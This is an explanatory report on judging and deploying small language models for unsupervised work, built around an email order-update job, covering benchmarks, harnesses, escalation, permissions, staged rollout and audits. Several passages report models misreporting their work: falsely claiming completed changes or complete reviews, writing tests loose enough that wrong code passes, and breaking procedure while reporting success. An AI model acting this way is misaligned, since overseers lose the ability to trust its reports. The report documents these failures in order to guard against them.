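Developers often replace their small models, and a new version can sometimes do work that the old one couldn't. A firm that has approved a model for one job will soon have to decide whether the next version can take on a riskier one. Higher benchmark scores are a reason to consider the change, but most benchmarks don't measure whether a model completes whole runs correctly, which unsupervised work requires.

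### Gains in 2025 and 2026

The largest reported gains are Anthropic's. Free Press Journal gives the company's own figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5, released a year apart. The score rose from 0.0 to 39.2 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, and from 15.7 to 72.4 percent on the offline subset of OSWorld 2.1, a set of desktop computer tasks.

When Haiku 4.5 appeared in October 2025, Anthropic claimed that it coded about as well as Claude Sonnet 4, a leading model five months earlier. VentureBeat reported that it scored 41.0 percent on the version of Terminal-Bench then in use. It scored zero on version 4.0 because the tasks had become harder. Comparing 41.0 with 39.2 would therefore wrongly suggest that Haiku had got slightly worse in a year.

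The evidence conflicts on whether GPT-6 Luna is better than GPT-5.6 Luna. According to Business Today's *OpenAI expands GPT 6 lineup with Sol and Luna models*, OpenAI reports that the new model scored 5.4 percentage points higher on AutomationBench at high reasoning effort and cost 58 percent less per task. Help Net Security describes AutomationBench as a test of office workflows in which agents use 47 tools across departments such as sales, finance and support. But Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Sol and Luna* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis, which is independent of OpenAI, scored the new Luna two points lower than the old one on its Coding Agent Index.

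Both results could be right, because one test covers office work and the other covers coding. The drop seems larger on Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis's *GPT-5.6 Luna vs Grok 4.3* gives the old Luna 38 on version 4.3 of the index, while Meta's table from November gives the new Luna 28. Meta doesn't state the version, so a change in the index may explain some of the difference. Switching would therefore probably lower the bill for a firm that uses GPT-5.6 Luna, but it might not improve the work.

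Simon Couch (2026), in *8B LLMs can almost do basic agentic coding*, measured progress by repeating one small test. He ran each model ten times on his laptop, and in each run it had to navigate a code repository and make a simple change. In December 2025, every local model he tried failed all ten runs. By April 2026, Gemma 4 26B-A4B and Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B had each succeeded nine times. Among the smaller models he tried in September, Granite 4.2 8B succeeded eight times, Ornith 1.5 9B succeeded six times, and three models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters never succeeded.

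This is good evidence of a real change, because the task stayed the same and Couch wasn't selling any of the models. But it is weak evidence about reliability, because all ten runs were attempts at one task, and with eight successes the true success rate could be anywhere from 44 to 97 percent.

Muse Ember is in its first version, so it has no predecessor. The table below instead uses Meta's figures to compare it with its two rivals at maximum reasoning effort, and adds a larger model for each test. The larger models' scores come from Artificial Analysis (2026) for AutomationBench-AA, from Anthropic for Terminal-Bench, and from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) for the overall index.

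| Test | Muse Ember | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna | A larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA (office workflows) | 37.8 | 13.9 | 20.2 | 69 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 40.9 | 39.2 | 16.4 | 70.6 (Claude Sonnet 5.5) |
| Intelligence Index (overall) | 36 | 36 | 28 | 59 (Claude Opus 5.5) |

The small models rank differently on different tests, and a firm that chose by the overall index would miss these differences. Haiku 5.5 ties with Muse Ember on the overall index but does worse than Luna on office workflows, the test closest to the email job. On FrontierCode, where graders judge whether code is fit to merge into a real project, Haiku 5.5 beats Muse Ember by 34.9 to 27.2.

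### Partial credit and finished tasks

Meta reports two scores for OSWorld 2.1. One gives partial credit for partly completed tasks, and the other counts only finished tasks. The last column below is calculated from these scores, assuming that a finished task earns full credit.

| Model | With partial credit | Tasks fully completed | Average credit on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Ember | 69.5% | 33.8% | 54% |
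| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 68.9% | 27.8% | 57% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 50.5% | 17.0% | 40% |

Measured by partial credit, Haiku 5.5 appears to do about two-thirds of the work, but it finishes little more than a quarter of the tasks. Partial credit makes sense when a person will complete the job. In a background run, nobody is there to do that, and when a task is 57 percent done, the model may have changed only one of two orders.

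Anthropic's 72.4 percent for Haiku 5.5 is probably a partial-credit score too, because it is close to the model's partial-credit score of 68.9 percent on the offline subset and far from the 27.8 percent of tasks it finished there. If so, the rise of 57 points from Haiku 4.5 overstates the gain for unsupervised work. Haiku 4.5 can't have finished more than 15.7 percent of tasks, because that was its partial-credit score. If the offline subset resembles the full test, the share of finished tasks rose by between 12 and 28 points, which is still a large gain.

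Published scores also tend to come from the most expensive setting. Haiku 5.5 scored 36.2 on the Intelligence Index at maximum effort but 24.6 at medium effort, where a test task cost less than a quarter as much. A firm that picks a model for its top score and then runs it at a cheaper setting will get much weaker performance.

### The same model in another harness

A model's score can also depend on the software around it. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune asked GPT-5.6 Luna to write code to calculate how a solid structure moves under load. When Luna answered in one reply, without tools, all five attempts were correct. When it worked in OpenHands, a harness that let it run code, edit files and browse the web, it completed all five runs, but every result was wrong.

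That is an extreme case. Across 102 pairs of model and task, OpenHands raised the number of successes in 31 and lowered it in 18. A simpler harness, which only let models run and submit code, raised it in 41 and lowered it in 12. DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded in 32.9 percent of attempts without tools, 44.7 percent in OpenHands and 65.9 percent in the simpler harness.

In the simpler harness, Luna's pass@3 rose from 70.6 to 80.6 percent, but its pass^3 went from 38.8 to 38.2 percent. The tools helped Luna succeed occasionally on more tasks without making it more dependable. The email job needs dependability, so the firm should test each new model in the harness it will use.

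### Classification and extraction

The least risky role for a small model is to read a short text and return a label or a value for other software to use. Anthropic recommends Haiku 5.5 for classification, and Meta recommends Muse Ember for routing and extraction.

Overall accuracy isn't enough to qualify a model for this role, because the two possible mistakes have different consequences. If the model mistakes another email for an order email, the database search will probably find no match and the harness will flag the email. If it rejects an order email, the run ends and no later check covers that email. If 300 of the night's 500 emails concern orders and the model rejects 1 percent of those 300, the firm loses three updates a night, at $40 each. The test should therefore measure the share of order emails that the model rejects. To support a rate below 1 percent, the model has to accept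 299 order emails in a row.

For extraction, the firm needs to count wrong values and invented values separately, and include emails that lack the value in the test. The harness's existing check on order numbers catches most invented values.

Results on long documents are much less encouraging. GDP.pdf tests models on professional questions about 100 PDFs totaling 4,592 pages. Artificial Analysis (2026) counts an answer as a pass only if it meets every expert-written criterion. Muse Ember and GPT-6 Luna each pass 22.8 percent of tasks, and Haiku 5.5 passes 20.8 percent. GPT-6 Astra led in September with 33.2 percent.

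Some of the failures may be small. The test has 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per document. If each document has one task and the criteria are independent, a model that meets 89 percent of criteria meets all the criteria for only about 23 percent of tasks. But a missed exclusion in a contract can matter more than everything the model got right, and a larger model would help only somewhat.

Present results therefore support using small models to extract values from short texts if code can check the values and the model has passed a test on the firm's own mail, but not unsupervised extraction from long contracts. Meta's page quotes Box, a document storage company, praising Muse Ember's contract reviews, but the quotation includes no error rate.

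### Summarizing and condensing memory

Condensing a long session is riskier than classification, even though the model only writes text, because every later step depends on what the summary keeps.

Small losses add up when a harness condenses the same session repeatedly. If each summary has a 99 percent chance of keeping a given instruction, the instruction has an 82 percent chance of surviving 20 summaries. To test this, the firm can place known instructions and facts early in a long session, have the model condense it as many times as it would in service, and check what remains. Some of the facts should change partway through. If a supplier moves a delivery twice, for example, the summary should keep only the latest date.

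Anthropic recommends Haiku 5.5 for summarizing and compaction. But the scores Free Press Journal reports are for computer use and command-line work, and Meta's table doesn't include a test of summaries either. Until there is better evidence, a small model should condense only material that the harness can retrieve in full. The harness should copy standing instructions word for word into each new context, so that they never depend on a summary.

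The email job can avoid some of this risk. Ordinary code can list a supplier's open orders from the database each afternoon, so the model only has to summarize the correspondence about them.

### Read-only research

A model that searches and reports can't damage the records it reads, but it can miss things. In *Small Models Have Arrived*, French-Owen (2026), who co-founded the software company Segment, describes using GPT-5.6 Luna to search thousands of his own emails for tens of cents. He also had it research his interests and build a personal news page for about ten cents, and called the results pretty decent. He didn't count what the model missed.

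What the firm needs from such a model depends on the question. If the model reports that a supplier agreed to a discount in March and links to the email, a clerk can confirm it in seconds. If it reports that no supplier has complained about late payment, the clerk has to repeat the search to check. Smyth and colleagues found false claims of complete reviews, which are a strong reason not to accept a small model's report that it found nothing.

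To test a model for this role, the firm can hide 40 relevant emails among 2,000 and count how many the model finds. The harness should record which emails the model opened and attach that list to the report.

OpenAI tested factual accuracy on real conversations in which users had flagged a mistake. At higher effort levels, GPT-6 Luna matched the much more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol. This supports the view that small models now make fewer false statements, but it provides little evidence about omissions.

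Present results support using small models to search and return findings with links. The safety of this role also depends on the model's tools. A model with web access can leak a confidential email by putting its text into a search query, so a research tool that reads private files shouldn't also have access to the open web.

### Subtasks for a larger model

Developers most consistently recommend small models for work directed by a larger model. TechBriefly (2025) reports that Anthropic advised customers to have Sonnet 4.5 plan the work and a pool of Haiku 4.5 models carry it out in parallel. Meta divides the work between Muse Wonder and Muse Ember in the same way.

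A small model can be useful here even if it often fails. Suppose the small model attempts each subtask, the larger one checks the result, and the larger one redoes the failures. If *p* is the small model's success rate, *c_s* the cost of its attempt, *v* the cost of the check and *c_L* the cost of having the larger model do the subtask itself, then

expected cost = c_s + v + (1 − p)·c_L

This is less than *c_L* whenever

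p > (c_s + v) / c_L

According to Mint, Meta estimates that an average test task costs $0.14 on Muse Ember and $2.39 on its larger Muse Spark 1.3. If a check costs $0.60, the small model needs to succeed 31 percent of the time to save money. The saving is 7 percent at a 38 percent success rate, which is roughly Muse Ember's score on office workflows, and rises to 59 percent at a 90 percent success rate.

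The calculation assumes that the larger model catches every failure. If it misses some, the saving must also cover the damage they cause. A firm should therefore compare the finished work of the two models together with the larger model's work alone, over repeated runs, because testing the small model by itself won't show how many of its mistakes the larger one misses.

Results from Hamdi and colleagues suggest that a small model may be suited to writing tests for code even if it often fails to write the code correctly. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote correct engineering code in only 54.1 percent of its single attempts, but ranked third of 15 models at writing tests for such code. On average, 74.3 percent of its tests accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones, compared with 49.9 percent for Claude Fable 5.1, the best model at writing the code.

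They then paired two large models, GPT-6 Astra as programmer and Fable 5.1 as tester. The tester couldn't see the code but had to approve it before submission. The pair's pass^3 was 88.8 percent, compared with 68.8 for Astra and 79.4 for Fable working alone without tools. They didn't try a small model as the tester, so it's unknown whether Luna could fill that role.

A small model's tests of its own work are much less reliable. In one failed run, Luna wrote a test with a tolerance larger than the correct answer, so a program that returned zero would have passed. In 28.5 percent of 249 failed runs by six models, the tests shared a mistake with the code. The larger model should therefore check a subtask against the original material rather than rely on the small model's report that its tests passed.

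### Reversible writes

The email job belongs here. Its model has to reach the 98.2 percent target on the firm's own emails.

No public result comes near that figure. The best small model on AutomationBench-AA, Muse Ember, scores 37.8, and even GPT-6 Astra scores 69. If those were success rates for the email job, Muse Ember would fail on 311 emails a night and Astra on 155. But the benchmark's workflows involve many tools and departments, while the email job requires the model to make only four narrow decisions, and code does the rest. The scores are a good reason not to give a small model open-ended office work with write access, but only the firm's own test can show whether it can do the email job.

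An update is reversible only if someone can undo it before it does harm. The harness must have saved the old value, someone must have already tested restoring a saved value, and the warehouse must not have acted on the new one yet. The firm can gain time by holding the night's updates in a separate table until shortly before the staff arrive. A simple rule can then stop the whole batch if 80 orders have all moved to the same date.

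Code changes are often easier to undo than changes to business records. In one of its two failures in Couch's test, Granite 4.2 8B ran for almost an hour and left the file unparseable. A programmer can restore the old file in seconds. The smaller Granite 4.2 3B changed nothing in any of its ten runs, but reported making the change in most of them. A system that relied on those reports would have moved on to work that depended on code that didn't exist.

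### Irreversible actions

Payments, permanent deletions and messages to outsiders require more evidence of reliability than any firm can realistically collect. To support a claim that a model fails less than once in 100,000 runs, it would have to complete about 300,000 test runs without a failure. The model fees would be about $1,080, but paying a clerk to work out the correct answers, at two minutes per email, would cost $250,000. The firm receives 500 emails a day, so collecting that many would take 600 days, and by then the maker would probably have replaced the model.

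Present results don't support giving any small model this role unsupervised. The practical answer is to limit the model to preparatory work, such as drafting a reply to a supplier or setting up a payment, and have a person do the sending. An action also counts as irreversible if the deadline for undoing it is short. For example, an order cancelled at two in the morning may be impossible to restore after nine, when the supplier starts to resell the goods.

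### Are small models enough for most calls?

In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak and colleagues argue more broadly that small models are powerful enough for the language work in agents, suit it better than large models, and cost less for the vast majority of calls. They would use small models by default and call a large one sparingly, for general reasoning or open conversation.

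"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" argues mainly that an agent uses only a narrow part of what a language model can do. Long prompts and fixed formats restrict a general model to a few operations, so a small model trained on those operations should be enough. It should also make fewer formatting mistakes, because it has learned only one format. The paper says that serving a 7-billion-parameter model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as serving one with 70 to 175 billion.

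"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and answers quickly enough for one user, which in 2025 meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The makers of Haiku 5.5, Luna and Muse Ember don't publish the models' sizes, so results for these models are only indirect evidence about the paper's claim.

Belcak and colleagues answer several objections. The most common is that a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation, even on a narrow task, because performance rises predictably with size. A related hypothesis is that only large models develop a shared internal representation of meaning, which helps them generalize across languages and subjects.

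They give four replies to the first objection. The studies behind it kept model design the same, whereas some newer designs work particularly well at small sizes. Those studies also didn't consider that a firm can fine-tune a small model for its task. It is also practical to let small models reason for longer. Finally, agents break work into pieces so simple that a deeper grasp of meaning adds little.

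The table of current scores shows that the objection is right about the ranking. But the firm needs a model that is good enough, and a better one may not be worth its price. The reply about fine-tuning has support, since Podstawski's tiny models went from completing no graph tasks to completing most of the easier ones. The reply about reasoning is weaker, because Haiku 5.5 at maximum effort is still 23 points behind Opus 5.5 on the overall index.

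The fourth reply is the strongest, but it holds only if every piece of the task is simple. In the email job, extracting a date is simple, but choosing between two open orders may take as much judgment as the whole task.

The second objection is that a firm's own small model may cost more than using a provider's model. A provider that serves thousands of customers keeps its machines busy, while the firm's model may sit idle for most of the day and needs someone to maintain it. Belcak and colleagues accept that this depends on the case and consider the question open. Prices since then support the objection for a job of this size. The email job costs $657 a year on a hosted small model, while one hour of maintenance a month on a local server, by an engineer paid $60 an hour, would cost $720 a year. A firm with millions of emails, or one that can't send its mail to an outside company, could well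 reach a different answer.

They also grant that large models have a head start because the industry has built its tools and data centers around them. To help firms switch, they propose logging an agent's calls, removing private data, grouping similar calls, and fine-tuning a small model on each group, which takes 10,000 to 100,000 examples. At four model decisions per email, the email job would produce 10,000 examples in five nights.

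The makers' advice is close to this position. Anthropic recommends Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 over Haiku 5.5 for complex coding by agents. OpenAI presents Luna as a model for repeatable, high-volume tasks and Sol for more demanding work, and Franzen places Astra above both for the hardest jobs. The makers earn more when customers choose the expensive model, but their advice fits the scores. French-Owen is enthusiastic about small models but still uses the most capable models for nearly all his coding. He also says business use still needs several things, including new harnesses, protection against prompt injection, and permissions.

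The remaining disagreement is over how much of the work small models can do. Counting the calls they can handle is a poor way to settle it, because a small model could make three of the four decisions in the email job perfectly and still spoil the run by getting the fourth wrong. Belcak and colleagues don't say what success rate would be sufficient, and their evidence is mostly benchmark scores rather than whole runs repeated many times.

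The firm could give that fourth decision, picking the matching order, to a larger model. Artificial Analysis lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so 500 calls with 3,000 tokens in and 300 out would cost $18 a night. The larger model would pay for itself if it prevented one $40 silent failure every two nights. At a 97 percent success rate with three silent failures a night, that is about one in six. The small model would still handle the other three-quarters of the calls for less than a dollar.

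The right division of work will change as models improve. If a firm had ruled out laptop models after a test like Couch's in December 2025, its conclusion would have been out of date by April. Once a firm has 1,000 graded emails, it can try a new small model on the fourth decision for a few dollars in fees, though it should keep some fresh emails back for the final check. It should leave the harness unchanged during that test, or it won't know whether the model or the harness caused any difference.

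## Escalation, permissions and audits in service

A model that has passed its tests will still get emails it can't handle. Before the first live night, the firm has to decide who takes over those emails and what the model may change by itself. It also needs a way to tell later if the work is getting worse.

### Passing cases on

Escalation means passing a case from the small model to a larger model or a person. The small model tries every email, and the harness passes on a share *r*, usually those with low confidence or a failed check. If *c_small* and *c_large* are the costs of one attempt by each model, then

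cost per case = c_small + r·c_large

error rate = (1 − r)·e_accepted + r·e_escalated

where *e_accepted* is the error rate among results the harness accepts from the small model, and *e_escalated* is the error rate among the cases it passes on. Suppose the harness passes on 15 percent of emails, 1 percent of the accepted updates are wrong, and the larger model gets 4 percent of its emails wrong. The overall error rate is 0.85 × 1% + 0.15 × 4%, or 1.45 percent.

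The larger model has the higher error rate because it receives mostly hard emails. Its average score on ordinary mail would overstate its accuracy on these, so the firm has to test it on emails that the small model escalated.

Escalation saves a lot in fees. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Luna* puts the cost of a test task at $0.01 for GPT-5.6 Luna and $0.46 for GPT-6 Astra, both at low reasoning effort. If Luna tries every task and escalates 15 percent to Astra, the average cost is about $0.08 per task, a sixth of the cost of using Astra for everything. At the prices assumed earlier for the email job, the fees would be $23 a night instead of $144.

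An error rate of 1.45 percent does not show that the 98.2 percent target has been met, because that target assumed that the harness flags four in five failures. Here the flagged emails have already gone to the larger model, so the remaining errors, about seven a night, are all silent.

The table compares the options for a small model that gets 15 of 500 emails wrong. It assumes that the larger model would get 1 percent of all emails wrong and that a clerk catches every mistake.

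| Arrangement | Silent failures a night | Nightly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every update from the small model | 15 | $602 |
| Use the larger model for every email | 5 | $344 |
| Pass 75 emails to the larger model | about 7 | $313 |
| Pass 75 emails to a clerk | about 4 | $204 |
| Have a clerk read every update | 0 | $101 |

The clerk is a better choice than the larger model for the 75 hard emails. Having the clerk read and correct them costs $32, while the larger model costs $22 to run and makes three mistakes that cost $120 in total. The larger model would be cheaper only if it got fewer than about one in 290 of these emails wrong. Its advantage is that it can work at two in the morning, while emails left for a clerk keep the old dates in the database until someone arrives.

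Reading every accepted update costs least because 1 percent of them contain errors, and reading is worthwhile unless that rate is below about 0.4 percent. The harness should escalate more emails, or check them better, until the error rate falls below that threshold.

### When confidence is misleading

If the small model's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, the harness in effect picks 75 emails at random to pass to the larger model. The 425 it accepts still contain about 13 errors. The overall error rate falls only from 3 to 2.7 percent, so the firm pays $22 to avoid one or two errors. The result is worse if the small model is most confident about the emails it misreads, perhaps because a supplier has reused an old order number. Those emails never reach the larger model, so it cannot correct the errors.

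Asking a second model which results look doubtful may not help much. Sediqin and colleagues cite work by Advani and others in which no model judge scored above 0.65 AUROC at detecting false claims of success. In the audit by Sediqin and colleagues, models only label pieces of evidence, by majority vote, and a fixed rule determines the verdict. In the email job, a model can likewise answer a narrow question, such as whether the email mentions a second order, and code can then determine whether to escalate.

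A larger model may also repeat the small one's mistake, just as repeated votes can share an error. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together. Different models from one maker may well share some weaknesses too.

The handoff can lose information too. Pan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a chain of agents that receives no new information can do worse than a single decision maker with all the information, because each agent may distort what it passes along. The harness should therefore send the larger model the original email and the list of orders, not the small model's summary.

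### Choosing the model before the attempt

Routing means choosing a model before either one tries the task. Its cost per case is

cost per case = c_router + (1 − r)·c_small + r·c_large

Unlike escalation, routing skips the small model's attempt on cases that go to the larger model, but it adds the cost of the router. For 75 emails, the saving is 27 cents a night, which is too little to matter. Routing is more useful when a user is waiting for the answer, or when a failed attempt leaves something the next model has to clean up.

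OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* argues that a top model may be the best value even for a routine request if it gets the answer right the first time, because this avoids retries, delay and review. This is true for emails where the larger model prevents at least one silent failure per 140 emails, since it costs about 28 cents more per email and a silent failure costs $40.

A router can use facts that don't depend on a model's confidence in its own answer. After searching the database, the harness can count the supplier's open orders and send every email from a supplier with two or more to the larger model. This rule works even when the small model is confidently wrong. It fails on hard emails that look easy, such as one about an order that nobody has entered yet, where the search finds a single plausible match. The firm can use both methods, routing the known hard cases by rule and escalating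 doubtful results among the rest.

Adding a medium-sized model may not help. Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) found that for every effort setting of Terra, the middle model, either Luna or Sol had a setting that scored higher at no extra cost or matched it for less. Newer models have since replaced these three, and an overall index is only a rough guide to how well a model does one particular job. Still, trying the small model at a higher effort setting is worthwhile before paying for a second model.

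### Limiting what the model may change

Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but giving the agent no more authority than untrusted software. The written procedure names the permitted tools and targets, the forbidden actions, and the conditions for stopping or asking for help. The firm then has to build these rules into permissions and checks that the agent can't waive.

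OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four permission levels for connected apps: ask before everything, read without asking, take low-risk actions without asking, or take all supported actions. The standard account-wide and workspace-wide settings don't offer the fourth level. OpenAI gives editing a record as an example of an action that may need extra review, and the email job does this hundreds of times a night. The firm therefore needs finer limits than these levels provide, such as a database account that can change delivery dates and quantities but no other field.

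Passing work to another agent shouldn't widen these limits. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which longer chains of delegation led to more unauthorized actions in some systems, although the agents also completed more tasks. A larger model that takes over a hard email should have the same restricted account as the small one.

Read-only access is the strictest useful limit. OpenAI's Dots, launched in September 2026, are personal agents that have read-only access when they do work nobody has requested. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots* reports that they run on GPT-6 Astra, so they don't use a small model, but the same limit would suit agents that do.

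Between requests, a dot can search the user's connected apps for anything useful, which OpenAI calls proactive research. According to OpenAI's help page, quoted in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, the dot can read permitted sources and save private notes, but its research tools can't directly send messages to other people, change content through plugins, or control a browser or computer. The launch statement quoted in Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* also describes the tools as read-only. Users can write rules that loosen or tighten approval requirements for other actions, but these rules can't lift the limits on research.

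Saving notes counts as a write action, because a wrong note can affect later work. According to Search Engine Journal, disconnecting an app doesn't erase what a dot has already saved from it, and at launch users couldn't view or edit individual memories. They could only reset the whole dot, which also deleted its conversations and scheduled tasks. If the email job keeps notes about suppliers, each note should link to its source email, so that a clerk can check the note and delete it without deleting the others.

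Dots can also prepare an action and hold it for approval. In OpenAI's example, a dot found that a tester hadn't billed a publication for an article, wrote the invoice, and sent it once he approved it. If the email job drafts replies to suppliers, the clerk who approves them needs to see the supplier's email beside each draft, because a polite, well-written reply may confirm the wrong date.

Spending needs a nightly limit as well as a limit on each action. If a model may order up to $200 of parts per email, 500 emails could cost $100,000 in a night. A nightly limit of $1,000 caps the loss. The harness has to keep the running total, because each email starts a new conversation that doesn't include the model's other orders. For deletions, the harness can hide a record when the model issues a delete command, and a separate program can remove it after 30 days if nobody has objected.

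An undo log makes bad updates reversible. Each entry should contain the email, the order, the field, the old and new values, the time, and the versions of the model and prompt. Before restoring an old value, the harness has to check that the field still contains what the model wrote. If a clerk has since corrected the field, an automatic undo would replace the correction with an outdated value. A clerk who finds one error and suspects more can also use the log to find other updates made with the same model and prompt versions.

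Taking away a permission can require changes in more than one place. OpenAI treats an outside service's approval, the scope of that approval, and ChatGPT's own action settings as separate checks. Changing the policy for future actions doesn't withdraw consent the service has already recorded. A firm that narrows its model's role should therefore also remove the old rights from the database account, or a later change to the harness could make them usable again.

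### Releasing the model in stages

The safest first stage is a shadow run, in which the model processes the real mail every night but writes its updates to a separate table that nobody uses. Clerks do the job as before, and each morning a program compares their updates with the model's.

| Stage | What takes effect | What clerks do | When to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | Only the clerks' updates | Process every email and review disagreements | No more than ten failures in 1,000 emails |
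| Reversible cases | The model's updates for suppliers with one open order and deliveries more than a week away | Read these updates the next morning and process all other emails | Two weeks within the target and no forbidden action |
| Wider use | The model's unflagged updates for all suppliers it has been tested on | Handle flagged emails and new suppliers, and audit a random sample | Doesn't apply |

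The shadow run is cheap because there are few disagreements to check. If clerks get five emails a night wrong and the model gets 15 wrong, there are at most 20 disagreements, which a clerk can check in 40 minutes for $17. The shadow run also shows how often the job stops for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a server being down. Sediqin and colleagues exclude these interrupted runs from their stability test because they want to measure the agent alone, but the firm should count them because the warehouse still misses an update.

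A shadow run misses two kinds of failure. If the clerk and the model make the same mistake, the comparison shows agreement. And because the clerks' values go into the database every morning, the model never works with its own errors from the night before. The second stage shows whether those errors spread, while a clerk can still correct them before a truck leaves.

AI companies also release products in stages, but not always for reasons of reliability. OpenAI first offered Dots to subscribers on some of its more expensive plans. According to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave two reasons: the agents need a lot of computing power, and a limited release would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use them. On 2 December, OpenAI extended Dots to the cheaper Plus plan and said efficiency improvements had made this possible. The expansion is therefore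 weak evidence that Dots had become more reliable.

Before the first live night, when nobody has a reason to defend the project, the firm should write down its conditions for stopping the job. One attempt to change bank details or make a payment should stop it at once, even if the harness blocked the attempt. For ordinary errors, the firm can set a limit for each block of 500 emails that clerks have checked. A model that just meets the 98.2 percent target makes nine errors per block on average.

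If the limit is 16 errors, such a model reaches it by chance in about 2 percent of blocks. A model that has fallen to 94 percent almost always reaches it within one block. But a model at 97 percent reaches it in only 43 percent of blocks, so a smaller decline may take several blocks to show.

Stopping the model also requires people who can take over its work. A clerk would need about 17 hours to handle 500 emails. A firm that has moved all its clerks to other jobs may have to keep a failing model running.

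### Random audits

Once clerks stop reading every update, silent failures can continue for weeks. In a random audit, code picks a sample of the night's emails and a clerk checks what the model did with them. The sample should come from the emails that raised no flag and must include those the model dismissed as unrelated to any order.

Suppose the job has three silent failures a night on average, a rate of 0.6 percent. If a clerk checks 50 emails, the chance of finding at least one failure is

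1 − 0.994⁵⁰ = 0.26

Over five nights the clerk checks 250 emails, and the chance of finding at least one silent failure rises to 78 percent. If the flags stop working and all 15 of the night's failures become silent, a single night's audit has the same chance.

An audit of this size covers only a tenth of the emails, so it corrects few errors. Its main use is to estimate how many remain. Even if the clerk finds nothing wrong in 250 emails, the true rate of silent failure could still be as high as 1.2 percent, or six a night. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.6 percent takes 498 emails without a silent failure, or ten nights of audits. At the 98.2 percent target, with four in five failures flagged, silent failures should affect 0.36 percent of emails. Confirming a rate that low takes 831 emails without a silent failure, or 17 nights.

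These calculations treat every email as a separate case with the same risk, but Pan and colleagues warn that failures in service tend to cluster. One supplier might change its template and cause 20 errors in one night, so ten nights without errors can't rule out many errors on the eleventh.

A clerk can audit the model's updates in two ways. The quick method is to read each email beside the model's update, which takes 20 seconds per email and costs $7 for 50, but people tend to approve an answer that is already in front of them. The slow method is to work out the update first and then compare it with the model's, which takes two minutes per email and costs $42 for 50. The firm could use the slow method for ten emails a night and the quick one for the other 40, which costs about $14. If the clerk keeps finding errors at a higher rate with the slow method, the quick one is missing some.

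The clerk should also check the log for broken rules, as in the tests before release. Sediqin and colleagues cite research that found agents broke the required procedure in 27 to 78 percent of the successes they reported. For example, a model might get the right answer by opening another customer's file to find a missing order number.

Some emails will be impossible to judge, perhaps because they refer to a phone call. Sediqin and colleagues don't count a result as trusted if they can't verify it. The clerk should likewise record these emails separately, since counting them as correct would lower the measured error rate.

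The firm can audit risky updates more heavily, such as by checking every change worth more than $10,000. But it should leave those checks out of its estimate of the whole job's failure rate, because large changes may fail more or less often than small ones. It can also plant a few emails with known problems every night. If the harness doesn't flag them, the firm learns the next morning that the flags aren't working properly.

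When an audit finds an error, the clerk should search the log for other emails of the same kind and add the case to the test set. The clerk should also record how many such emails the model handled. Pan and colleagues point out that a failure rate can't be calculated from accounts of failures without a record of how much the system was used. Three errors in ten emails from one supplier call for a new rule, but three errors in 3,000 may not.

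### Testing again after a change

Pan and colleagues treat evidence of a system's reliability as valid only for the configuration tested. A change to the model, prompt, tools or workflow means testing the affected parts again.

Such changes are frequent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) list several between 29 September and 26 October. The company introduced GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra for some kinds of work, brought GPT-6 to ordinary chats, and retired one way of connecting company files. A firm that builds its own harness, instead of using a finished product like ChatGPT, may have more control over when its model changes, but it still depends on a database and an email system that other people update.

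A new model with a higher average score still needs testing, because the harness may flag a smaller share of its failures. If the new model cuts nightly failures from 15 to 10 but raises the number of silent ones from 3 to 6, the success rate rises from 97 to 98 percent, but the nightly loss also rises, from $144 to $248.

The confidence threshold can also stop working when a new model replaces the old one. For example, a harness might send a clerk every email for which the model outputs a confidence below 90 percent, which was 75 emails a night with the old model. If the new model outputs 95 percent for nearly everything, the clerk gets almost none. The shorter queue looks like an improvement until an audit finds the errors.

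The higher score may be luck. Sediqin and colleagues cite an analysis of 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified in which scores based on one run per task varied by up to 6 percentage points, depending on which run the researchers picked.

Not every change requires the full set of tests.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model version, compression or effort setting | Everything, including the confidence threshold |
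| New prompt | Graded emails, hostile emails and the confidence threshold |
| New version of the database or search tool | Changed formats, tool faults and the undo log |
| New rule in the harness | Emails the rule should affect, and a sample that it shouldn't |
| New supplier or language | A shadow run on that supplier's mail |

Once a new model has passed the test on the graded emails, it can do a shadow run beside the old one. The hardest changes to track are the ones the agent makes to itself by saving notes or rules. Pan and colleagues recommend treating each of these changes as a new version that needs its own test. Testing every note would be impractical in the email job, but the harness can save a dated copy of the notes each night so a clerk who finds an error can see which note the model was using.

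The firm should keep the old model available until the new one has completed all the stages. If the model is downloadable, the firm can do this by keeping a copy of the file. If it is hosted, the maker decides when to withdraw the old version, so the firm should find out the withdrawal date and start testing the replacement early enough to finish before then.
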